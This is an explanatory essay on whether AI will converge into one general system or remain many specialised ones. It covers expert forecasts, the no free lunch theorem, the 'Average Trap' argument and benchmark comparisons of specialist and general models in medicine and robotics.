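# Will AI become one all-encompassing system or stay divided into many, and what division would cost

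## What the claim says and what "a single AI system" could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people use intelligence, such as understanding language, recognising images, planning and making predictions. For most of the field's history, each AI program did one job, such as playing chess or turning speech into text. More recently, developers have built models that do many jobs. Some forecasters expect AI to grow into one all-encompassing system, while others expect many separate systems. Separate systems raise the worry that society would miss benefits that depend on combining what different institutions know.

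A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training. They give the model an example, such as a sentence with the next word hidden, and compare its output with the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts each number so that the output would have been slightly closer, and this repeats over enormous quantities of data. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) puts the language model GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training data. After training, the parameters stay fixed while people use the model, for example by typing a question or uploading a scan. Information from one conversation is therefore unavailable in a later one unless the developer trains the model on it or someone stores it where the model can look it up.

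A specialised system is an AI system built or tuned for one field or task, such as forecasting storms. A general-purpose model is one trained model that handles many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and reading images. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. Definitions of AGI differ in how much of that range a machine has to cover, and much of the disagreement about when AGI will come stems from this difference.

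The claim that AI will stay divided, at a cost to society, contains three propositions:

1. AI will remain a collection of separate, specialised systems unless there is a major advance.
2. The advance that could end the division is AGI or quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations.
3. Divided AI cannot deliver social benefits that depend on integration, meaning the combining of knowledge and action across society.

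The claim combines a forecast, a theory of what would overturn the forecast, and a judgement about consequences, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a person could accept that AI will stay divided and still think the separate systems will work together well enough.

### Three things "single" can mean

People sometimes use "a single AI system" to mean one model that does everything. Someone who uses the same chatbot to draft a complaint to a landlord, identify a plant from a photograph and repair a spreadsheet formula has a single system in this sense, even if there are many rival chatbots.

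"Single" can also mean one system that everyone uses. If every driver in a town follows the same navigation app, the town has a single navigation system, even though the app does nothing else. Whether a system is single in this sense depends on how many people rely on one supplier.

Or it can mean one connected system that shares information and goals. Air traffic control is a rough example. The control centres, radars and aircraft are separate machines with separate owners, but they pass positions and instructions to one another and all work to keep planes apart. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top.

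A silo is a system that cannot access or use the data, results or goals of other systems whose work is relevant to its own. Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange information and act on it correctly. If a laboratory sends a blood-test result and the receiving hospital's software reads it in the wrong unit, the two systems have exchanged information but are not interoperable.

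AI can be a single system in one of these senses and divided in another. Suppose one company's general-purpose model runs in a thousand hospitals. They all use the same parameters for many tasks and depend on one supplier, but they share no data, so a patient's history is split among the hospitals that treated her. A woman has a severe reaction to an antibiotic at one hospital, and the model helps the staff write it up. A month later she arrives unconscious at another, where the doctors ask the same model for a suitable antibiotic. It may well suggest the drug she reacted to, because her case never changed the parameters and the record of it stayed in the first hospital's database.

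Several specialised systems can also form one connected system. For example, a hospital might buy its scan reader, prescription checker and bed planner from three companies, and the three programs might exchange records without error. Some writers take the idea much further and imagine a patchwork AGI, in which general ability arises from many linked AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as search or software), though none has it alone.

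The word "all-encompassing" is also confusing, because AI can be everywhere without being one system. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), a canvassing of 386 experts by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, about 82% said that AI would play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in key functions of society within ten years or less. The center wrote of a "life-encircling AI infrastructure". That infrastructure could consist of thousands of products from companies that never exchange data.

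### Who has held these views

The three propositions tend to come from different writers. In 2022, the Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt made a careful case for the forecast that AI will stay divided. Borrowing from Darwin, he argued that "species" of narrow AI were filling specialist niches and would go on doing so. His evidence was AI's poor record of transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance at another. IBM's Deep Blue could evaluate 100 to 200 million chess positions a second and beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but extending that success to other tasks proved much harder. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz game Jeopardy in 2011, but when the company tried to turn it into a physician, it ended up with assistants for routine tasks.

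Shadbolt concluded that AGI was unlikely to appear any time soon, mainly because AI systems had so little contact with the world they reasoned about, though he saw nothing in principle to rule it out. Two points in his article fit poorly with the claim as a whole. He described GPT-3 as a foundation model, one that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, which already made it an exception to the pattern of separate species. He also expected data to become more densely connected across sectors, with "spectacular convergences" in diagnosis, forecasting and modelling, and he did not make any of this depend on AGI. His article supports the forecast of division but not the idea that division rules out integrated benefits.

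The other main source is the set of essays in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024). The Elon center canvassed 328 experts between October 4 and November 6, 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old, and 166 of them wrote replies to an open question about how AI would have changed life by 2040. The sample was not random, so the essays give a range of informed opinion at that date but don't show what share of the field held a given view.

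Stephan Adelson, a consultant on the internet and public health, wrote in his essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center that "there will be abundant AIs". He said this in passing, to explain why he had corrected "it" to "they" in a passage about companies using AI to profile people and sell them things. He did not argue that the many AIs would be unable to work together. In the same essay he looked forward to better treatment through "more-complete medical histories", the kind of benefit from combining information that divided AI is supposed to prevent.

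Another contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center explained that AIs were multiple "because so far they each really just do certain types of things well". This described the products of November 2023, and "so far" left room for change. But the contributor doubted the promises of general machine intelligence, noting that decades of attempts had failed and that human-like abilities still seemed some way off.

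Other respondents also expected many AIs, but they did not all mean the same thing. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *A Selection of Future Scenarios*, Maja Vujovic, a writer and trainer in Belgrade, doubted that AGI was likely and foresaw a swarm of "Artificial Specific Intelligences". Yet she also predicted that the big cloud companies would stifle other AI developers, much as the large car makers absorbed or destroyed the small ones. She therefore expected many specialised systems with few owners. In the Center's *Losses and Gains*, Axel Bruns, a professor of digital media in Australia, argued that language models were becoming cheaper to build and run, so the market would come to look less like search engines, with few providers, and more like 3D printers, with many vendors and local use. He expected the number of suppliers to grow, but the language models they supplied could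 each do many things.

Some contributors saw no trend towards division. Amy Sample Ward, who heads a network for technology in non-profit organisations, warned in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Specific Concerns* that power was condensing into "fewer and fewer systems, governments and individuals". In the Center's *Briefer Responses Tied to the Primary Research Question*, the NASA scientist Dennis Bushnell predicted a "Global Mind" that everyone would use, and Richard Bennett, who helped to create the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, thought that AI systems working in teams would overtake those working alone. Bennett's forecast is a bigger problem for the claim than Bushnell's, because in it separate systems combine without first becoming one.

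Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist who co-directed the 2023 AI Index (a yearly statistical report on the field), came close to saying that getting past the systems of the time would require a major advance. In his essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, he wrote that generative AI could not yet reason reliably with symbols, connect seamlessly to outside systems that can, or quote its sources correctly. He thought that more data would not fix this and that a solution might need "a total redesign". Many researchers still agreed with the general point in 2025. IBM's *Beyond big models* reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which most respondents believed that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, would not reach AGI by itself. Live Science ran a blunter headline, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence,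 scientists agree*. This evidence concerns how to reach AGI and does not show that AGI would bring separate systems together.

Less has been written about whether quantum computing would unify AI systems. Victoria Baines, a cybersecurity specialist, wrote for the Imagining the Digital Future Center that quantum computing should greatly expand processing power and so might speed up AI's development, but she did not suggest that it would unify AI systems.

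Jerome Glenn, co-founder of the futures research body The Millennium Project, came closest to linking AGI with integration. In his scenario in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *AI's Impact by 2040*, AGI begins in the 2030s "to integrate and manage countless artificial narrow intelligence programs". It runs flood control, waste management and millions of robotic vehicles, and the cost of running cities then starts to fall. The specialised programs still exist in this scenario, but a general system manages them. Glenn describes a benefit that AGI might bring, but he doesn't claim that only AGI could bring it.

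A survey by the research firm Emerj, *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, goes against the idea that AGI would end division. It asked 32 AI researchers with doctorates whether AI would unite under one orchestrating intelligence or remain an ecosystem of separate AIs after the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence. About 58% expected it to stay fragmented, 21% expected it to unite, and 21% answered neither or both. With 32 people, each answer moves the result by about three percentage points, so the exact split deserves little weight. The most common reason for expecting fragmentation was competition between companies and between states. One respondent, James Hughes, thought it unlikely that a Chinese government AI would merge with one from Google. Others expected AIs to communicate while remaining separate. A few gave technical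 reasons, including Alex Lu, who held that logically no single unified system can answer every question. (A related result in learning theory, the no free lunch theorem, says that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem.) Competitors would not stop competing just because they had become more intelligent, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects AGI to produce one system.

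The claim that division would lose social benefits has the least support in these writings. Boden (2017), a cognitive scientist, called AGI a "pipe dream" but expected AI to make reliable legal advice affordable and to help with diseases that are now incurable. Her examples only partly answer the claim, because a good legal adviser need not know anything about medicine. Problems that require several institutions to pool what they know would be harder for separate systems.

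Most of these opinions are now years old, and the technology has changed since. As of December 2026, several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer competing general-purpose models. Each model can write prose and software, interpret images and work through scientific problems, which once required separate systems. Raghu, Zaharia and Schmidt had already described the rise of the single general model as the biggest in a decade of AI advances in *Does One Large Model Rule Them All?* The forecast of division is therefore much weaker if it means that no single model can do many kinds of work. It could still prove right if it means that people won't all use one system, because the companies compete and governments can decide who gets access. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all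 foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer within hours. They became available again on July 1. Using the same model also doesn't connect institutions to each other. Two hospitals can run the same one today and still know nothing about each other's patients.

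## Whether learning theory rules out one model that is good at everything

Learning theory, the mathematics of how well machines can generalise from examples, bears on one meaning of "single system", a model that does everything. If the mathematics ruled out such a model, AI would stay divided in that sense however much money and ingenuity went into it. People who think the mathematics does rule it out usually cite the no free lunch theorem. Roughly, all methods perform equally well if every possible problem counts equally (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). Wolpert proved the theorem for learning from examples in 1996. In 1997, he and William Macready published a version for search, in which a program looks for the best of many options.

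### What the theorem proves

Suppose an email filter checks only whether a message's sender is in the address book and whether the message contains a link. That makes four kinds of message. A rule labels each kind as spam or not spam, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The filter is given the correct labels for three kinds and has to predict the fourth.

| Known sender | Contains a link | Label in training | First rule that fits | Second rule that fits |
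|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not spam | Not spam | Not spam |
| Yes | No | Not spam | Not spam | Not spam |
| No | Yes | Spam | Spam | Spam |
| No | No | Not seen | Spam | Not spam |

Both rules fit all of the filter's training examples but give opposite answers for the one remaining case. Each of the eight possible combinations of the three training labels leaves two such rules, and any guess is right for one of them. Every method of guessing is therefore right for exactly 8 of the 16 rules, whether it extends the obvious pattern or always predicts the opposite.

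*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a larger case with three features, which gives eight possible inputs and 256 possible rules. Once a method has seen the correct outputs for six inputs, four rules still fit the data. Whatever the method guesses for the last two inputs, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and neither right under the fourth, so its average accuracy on those two inputs is again one half. More training data does not change this average as long as some inputs remain unseen.

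In the version for search, a program that looks for the lowest point of a landscape by walking downhill does no better, averaged over every possible landscape, than one that walks uphill. Wolpert also imagines two scientists with the same set of learning methods. One uses cross-validation, a standard procedure that tests each method on data held back from training and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The other runs the same tests but keeps the method with the most errors. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first.

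The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every conceivable rule with equal weight, which no working scientist would do, because almost all of those rules are noise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. However many examples a learner has seen, the odds for the next one are still fifty-fifty.

Wolpert uses the equal weighting to compare methods and does not recommend it either. He writes that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. The probability that a method reaches a given level of performance is the sum, over all problems f, of P(f) × D(f). An engineer can change D(f), the chance that the method reaches that level on f, but not P(f), the chance that problem f arises.

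Wolpert still maintains that showing real problems are not evenly spread over all possible problems doesn't establish which method suits those problems, since the unevenness could favour a rival method just as well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that anyone who says all methods are equivalent must justify weighting all problems equally, and that Wolpert has not done so. They defend a weaker theorem that needs no weighting: for every method that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another method does well. In a textbook version, if there are at most half as many training examples as possible inputs, there is always a problem on which the method's expected error is above a quarter while some other method makes no errors.

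This weaker theorem is sound, and it means that no learner is universal. But it does not support the idea that many systems are better than one. Wolpert treats each of his two scientists as a single learning algorithm, which includes all of the scientist's methods and the rule for choosing among them. A thousand specialised systems with a fixed rule for choosing among them also count as a single learning algorithm, so the theorem limits them too. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) plots the performance of a general-purpose classifier and of others across all possible problems, and the area under every curve is the same.

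### The dispute over human generality

The theorem supports a case for specialised AI only when combined with an assumption about limited resources. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) adds such an assumption. One of its four authors is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning.

They begin with people, the usual model for general intelligence. They argue that evolution tuned humans for survival in the physical world, and that humans mistake their narrow range of skills for a general one because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. In their view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Many animals also do things that people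 cannot do well, such as finding their way by echo.

The next argument is that a system with finite energy should do better if it concentrates on a few tasks than if it spreads that energy over infinitely many, which would leave close to none for each. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same logic in biology, where an organism with traits for many environments never has the ideal set for any one. They also note that planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, so an agent that handles only certain environments and goals can take shortcuts that a fully general agent cannot. They conclude that different AI systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

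LeCun had already made the point about people on a podcast in December 2025, where he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models could in theory learn anything computable because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Hassabis also found it amazing that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

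Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is usually defined as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. General intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, is the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They say that people have neither. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, and argue that even if brains are, people's finite memory, time and attention limit them to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

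Neither side's point settles whether one model can be good at everything. A system that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one with the data and time available, so Hassabis's argument from Turing machines is little evidence of what a real model will learn. The reply about the tiny sliver is also weak, because it includes problems that nobody needs to solve. For example, a rule that sorts patients using 20 yes/no facts has to give an answer for each of about a million combinations of facts. A typical rule assigns those answers with no pattern, so writing it down takes about a million bits. Doctors have no use for almost all of these rules, so a system could fail on them and be no less useful to doctors.

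The argument about finite energy also assumes that the list of tasks is infinite and that learning one task doesn't help with the others. Real work meets neither condition, because the range of human tasks is finite and a model that learns to read English for contracts can use the same skill for recipes. When a definition of AGI covers only the human range of tasks, Goldfeder and colleagues object mainly to the word "general". They call only more sweeping definitions impossible, such as strong performance on everything computable.

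Their own goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, is very broad. Such a system could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He described the AI models that work well for proteins as "really specialized", but he also spoke of a hope for more generic ones. So LeCun, the best-known critic of general intelligence, expects machines to match the full human range, though he disputes the name "general intelligence" and doubts that today's language models will get there.

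### What real problems have in common

If a learning method's success depends on how well it suits the world's problems, then whether one model can be good at everything depends on how varied those problems are. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that real problems have far more in common than the problems the theorem averages over, so a single learner with a bias towards simple patterns can do well on most of them.

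Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A million 1s in a row have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. At most about one in 500,000 of all possible binary strings can be shortened by 20 or more digits, so the no free lunch average is almost entirely over patternless data. Under the theorem's assumptions, a learner that had seen a million 1s would still have to give even odds that the next digit was a 0.

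Real data are far from random. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes. When they shuffled the data at random, it compressed only to 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, so much of the saving came from patterns in the data and not from a wasteful file format. If the reviews had been random, the chance of compressing them this far would have been less than one in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

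The researchers next tested whether neural networks have a matching bias. They took tables of data on subjects such as link clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small network designed for photographs. Such networks exploit the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to belong to the same object. The networks performed well on the tables too, even though neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated. Their error on new data was close to a mathematical bound, which adds an allowance for the complexity of what a network has learned to its error on the training data.

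Language models also showed a bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer. GPT-3 might have learned this bias from human writing, so they also tested untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters. They generated a million sequences of ten binary digits with these networks, and repetitive sequences such as 0101010101 came up far more often than they would by chance, which suggests that at least some of the bias comes from the design of the network.

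Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could choose among 100 million candidate models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples. With more than 99% probability, the winner's measured error would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. So few examples are enough because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Testing 100 million models would be impractical, as Goldblum and colleagues admit, and the guarantee covers the accuracy of the test, not the quality of the candidates. Still, the result removes one supposed need for human specialists, since practitioners often take the no free lunch theorem to mean that an expert must choose a method by hand for each new problem.

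They also built a small example of a learner that adjusts itself. GoogLeNet, a fairly small image network, does well on small training sets, while the larger ViT-B/16 does better on large ones. The researchers blended the two networks' outputs, with a penalty that favoured GoogLeNet unless the data justified relying on ViT-B/16. The blend worked well on both small and large training sets, so nobody had to choose between the two networks.

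Wolpert answered earlier arguments of this type by saying that anyone who assumes simple problems are more likely has made an assumption about the world, which the theorem allows. This is correct, but it doesn't weaken Goldblum's case, which rests on evidence that the assumption holds for data from quite different fields. A more serious limit is that the networks in the table and image experiments learned each dataset separately. The results therefore show that one learning method can serve many fields, but not that one set of trained parameters can. AI could still end up divided into thousands of models trained with the same method. Goldblum and colleagues also accept that transformers, the usual design for language models, do a limited amount of computation per input and so fail on some simple problems.

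### The Average Trap

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that a single set of parameters performs worse when it has to cover many tasks. They call this problem the Average Trap. They want researchers to pursue AGI through many cooperating agents instead of ever larger single models.

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures its error. Suppose there are several tasks, and task k makes up a share αₖ of the work and has the loss Lₖ. A specialist can use the parameters θₖ that are best for its own task. A single model has to settle on one set, θ₀, that gives the lowest average loss across all tasks. Liao and colleagues derive the approximation:

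L(θ₀) ≈ Σ αₖLₖ(θₖ) + Σ (αₖ/2)(θ₀ − θₖ)ᵀHₖ(θ₀ − θₖ)

The first sum is the specialists' average loss. The second is the penalty for using one model. It grows with the distance between the compromise parameters and each specialist's, and Hₖ measures how steeply the loss for task k rises with that distance. The penalty is zero only if the same parameters are best for every task.

Let a model have one parameter, θ, and two equally common tasks with losses θ² and (θ − 2)². One specialist sets θ to 0, the other sets it to 2, and each reaches a loss of 0 on its own task. A single model minimises the average of the two losses, which is lowest at θ = 1, where both losses are 1 and so is their average. The formula gives the same penalty of 1, because H is 2 for both tasks and each contributes (½ ÷ 2) × 2 × 1² = ½.

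If the first loss is steeper, say 9θ², the compromise moves to θ = 0.2. The losses are then 0.36 and 3.24, so the second task accounts for 90% of the total loss. An average model can therefore be close to expert at one task and poor at another.

The trap depends on the single model having no input that identifies the task. Let θ be the model's answer, and suppose the correct answer is 0 for the first task and 2 for the second. The model does badly because it has to give the same answer to both. Now add an input z that is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second, and let the model output a + bz. With a = 0 and b = 2, it outputs 0 for the first task and 2 for the second, so both losses are 0. This takes two parameters, the same number as the two specialists have in total. General-purpose models get this sort of signal all the time, since a request to translate a letter is very different from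 a request to fix a program.

The formula does not account for this solution because its derivation assumes that each task has a single best setting, with the loss rising in every direction around it. In the model a + bz, the first task requires a = 0 but leaves b free, while the second requires a + b = 2. Each task therefore has a line of best settings, and the lines cross at a = 0, b = 2. A large network has many more parameters, and so more room for settings that suit several tasks at once.

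Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks violate their assumption about the shape of the loss, but argue that their conclusion still holds as long as the tasks require conflicting changes to the parameters. Such a conflict can disappear during training, however. For example, the model a + bz can start at a = 1, b = 0, where improving on the first task means lowering a, and improving on the second means raising both a and b. The tasks conflict over a, yet training on their average loss in small enough steps leads to a = 0, b = 2, where no change would improve either task.

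The rest of their paper also allows for this escape. They assume that the inputs for different tasks lie on different surfaces within the space of possible inputs, so an input often shows which task it belongs to. When they compare how much data each approach needs, they assume a single model large enough to fit every training example, which means it makes no compromise on its training data.

### Data needs and the choice of specialist

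Their other main argument is that a single model needs more data than a set of specialists. They estimate that a single model's error after N training examples is roughly N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the whole input. For K specialists, with a router that sends each request to the right one, they estimate an error of roughly K × N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions that matter in the most complex task. Halving the error therefore takes 2^D times as much data for the single model and 2^d times as much for the specialists. If D is 20 and d is 4, that is about a million times versus 16 times.

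The gap is that large because the derivation gives the specialists and the single model different information. Each specialist receives a map that reduces the input to the few dimensions that matter. The single model has to cover the whole space "in the absence of structural assumptions", and its slow rate is the rate for the hardest smooth functions on that space. Real data occupy only a small part of the space, as Liao and colleagues themselves assume, and a network that found this structure during training could learn much faster. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues strongly suggest that a large network would find at least some of it.

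The main comparison also assumes that the router makes almost no mistakes, an assumption Liao and colleagues later relax. If the router is a neural network, their bound on its error rate grows with the square root of the ratio of specialists to the examples used to train the router. With four times as many specialists, the router therefore needs four times as many examples to keep the same bound. Mistakes also do more harm as specialists become narrower. A program that reads only knee scans can't help a heart patient sent to it by mistake, whereas a general practitioner could still do something useful.

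From this, the paper concludes that the best number of specialists is neither very small nor very large, but its formula does not quite support that. The formula adds the cost of routing to a term of the form K × C/N^(1/d), where C is a constant. The paper describes this term as falling when K rises, but as written it rises with K unless dividing the work more finely also lowers d. If d stays the same, both terms grow and the best number of specialists is one. Finer division may well make each task simpler, but then the case for specialists depends on how much simpler, which the paper does not measure.

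The penalty also shrinks when tasks share structure. Liao and colleagues estimate that if tasks share a fraction γ of their structure, a fraction 1 − γ of the penalty remains, so at γ = 0.9 a tenth of it is left. They consider the trap mild for a narrow family of related tasks and severe for the breadth AGI would need. That may be right if human tasks have little in common, but they did not measure γ for human tasks, and the evidence for shared simple structure suggests it is well above zero.

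### What a finite model has to give up

Both arguments for specialisation allow it to happen inside one model. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a learned gate sends each piece of input to a few of the model's many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues place this design in the same mathematical category as their routed specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system for both proteins and laundry could match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for instance through such routing. Both arguments count against a model that puts every task through the same parameters in the same way. Neither gives a reason for a bank and a hospital to use different models, let alone models that can't exchange information.

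A finite model does have some limits. A one-gigabyte model has eight billion bits, enough to store about 7,600 of the patternless rules for sorting patients by 20 facts. To learn one more, it would have to forget another or become larger. Tasks with patterns take far less space and can share it, but a model that keeps taking on unrelated tasks will eventually run out. Goldfeder and colleagues describe a related problem, negative transfer, in which tasks compete for the same parameters and learning one makes the model worse at another.

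If training is perfect, a specialist with the same size and design as a general model can do at least as well on its own task, because it could have the same parameters. One general model can therefore match the best possible specialists of its size, but it can't beat them.

Actual developers rarely work under those conditions. A hundred specialists of that size take up a hundred times the storage of one, and a single general model with the same total storage might do better than all of them. Training data are also often scarce, whereas Liao and colleagues assume plenty for every task. A hospital with 200 scans of a rare bone disease could train a specialist on those scans alone, but that model would have to learn what a healthy bone looks like from very few pictures. A general model could have learned that from millions of other images. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun similarly hoped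 that researchers with little experimental data could start from a generic model and tune it.

Learning theory rules out a learner that succeeds on every conceivable problem, but not one finite model that is good at everything people want from it. The theory shows that a perfectly trained specialist would do at least as well as that model on its own task, but it doesn't establish how large the gap would be, which depends on the tasks, the size of the models and the data. A small gap would not matter to many users. For example, a clinic that needs letters translated, scans checked and appointments booked may prefer one model that does all three well to three that each do one slightly better.

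## Where specialised models still beat general ones, on quality and on price

Theory doesn't establish how far a specialised model would outperform a single general one, so the gap has to be measured in tests. In tests from 2025 and 2026, "specialised" covers quite different systems. Some are small models trained on little besides one institution's records. Others are general models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, on material from one field. Still others are products that combine a language model with a search engine, a library of sources and instructions written for one profession. Such a product can beat a general-purpose chatbot even if its underlying model is no better.

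### Medicine

Doctors already use both specialised and general AI tools. OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, estimates that 40% of physicians use it (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three general-purpose models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, on 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A panel of 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer, and either chose the better one or called them equal.

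On accuracy, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%. Across all opponents, wins minus losses came to +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. The general models could search the web, so access to recent literature alone does not explain OpenEvidence's lead. Length may explain some of GPT-5.5's poor result, because its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its pairs and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two.

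OpenEvidence also supplied the test questions and emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians. About 1% completed it, and roughly half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The tool's lead was smaller among doctors who did not use it, and fell to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a public medical benchmark.

Another study that month had the opposite result. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and a rival medical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Spichak reports that the general models did better on 500 benchmark questions and on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, where 12 doctors graded the answers. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging bad methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann stood by the work.

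According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team took its real questions from an institution's ChatGPT service. So in each study, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that won. Doctors probably send each tool the questions it handles well. The physician Adam Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each study's result could be correct for the questions it used.

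A larger test favours the general models, or at least OpenAI's. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities and checked whether 38 models made the same points as verified doctors' replies. GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%, while the best medical specialist, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%. But Baichuan M3 beat Gemini 3 Pro, a general model that scored 18.3%. The grader, GPT-4.1, is also from OpenAI and might have favoured the company's other models. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when they used it as a judge. The grader in *LiveMedBench* had less room for favouritism, though, because it only had to decide whether an answer met each item on a fixed list.

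Comparisons like this also mix up specialisation with size and age. Most of the medical models in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* did no better than several general ones, but because they also differed in scale and generation, the result can't show that medical training is useless. MedGemma gives a cleaner comparison, because Google made it by training its general model Gemma 3 further on medical material. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images and did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 on general tests. The most expensive rival model took 500 times as much computation to run as the smallest MedGemma.

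MedGemma's advantage does not extend to all medical work. In *PsychiatryBench*, it averaged 78.5%, against 80.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. MedGemma did especially well at assigning specific diagnoses, but on open-ended tasks such as planning how to manage a patient's illness, it scored 82% to 88%, while the best general models reached about 96%.

Specialised models most clearly beat general ones when the right answer depends on one institution's practices. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* trained a language model with only 0.1 billion parameters to sort patients' online requests by one hospital's rules. It did better than a general model 70 times its size and a medical model with far more knowledge of pharmacology. The task depends on details such as which desk at that hospital handles repeat prescriptions, which a model cannot learn from pharmacology.

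*MedJev* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting which patients will stay in hospital for more than a week. A simple method that weighs the words in a patient's record, trained on past admissions, beat an untuned medical language model by 0.045 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In both cases the small model had learned from local examples and the large one had not. A hospital could give the same examples to a general model, so these wins reflect access to data as much as the type of model.

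None of these tests followed patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

### Robots, and when many tasks help or hurt

Robotics allows more controlled comparisons, because researchers can train a specialist and a generalist in the same simulator. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trained a separate program to control a robot hand for each of ten objects, and then one program for all ten. The generalist succeeded in 68.3% of trials. The specialists' average success rate was 26 percentage points higher, but they had information from the simulator that a real robot's cameras and touch sensors could not supply.

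A second generalist in the same study gives a fairer comparison. The researchers trained it with the specialists' settings for 10,000 rounds, or 1,000 per object, the same as each specialist had, and it ended with a success rate of 56.0%. So covering ten objects did greatly lower the success rate of a single network of that size. The generalist that reached 68.3% had learned from recordings of the specialists' successful attempts.

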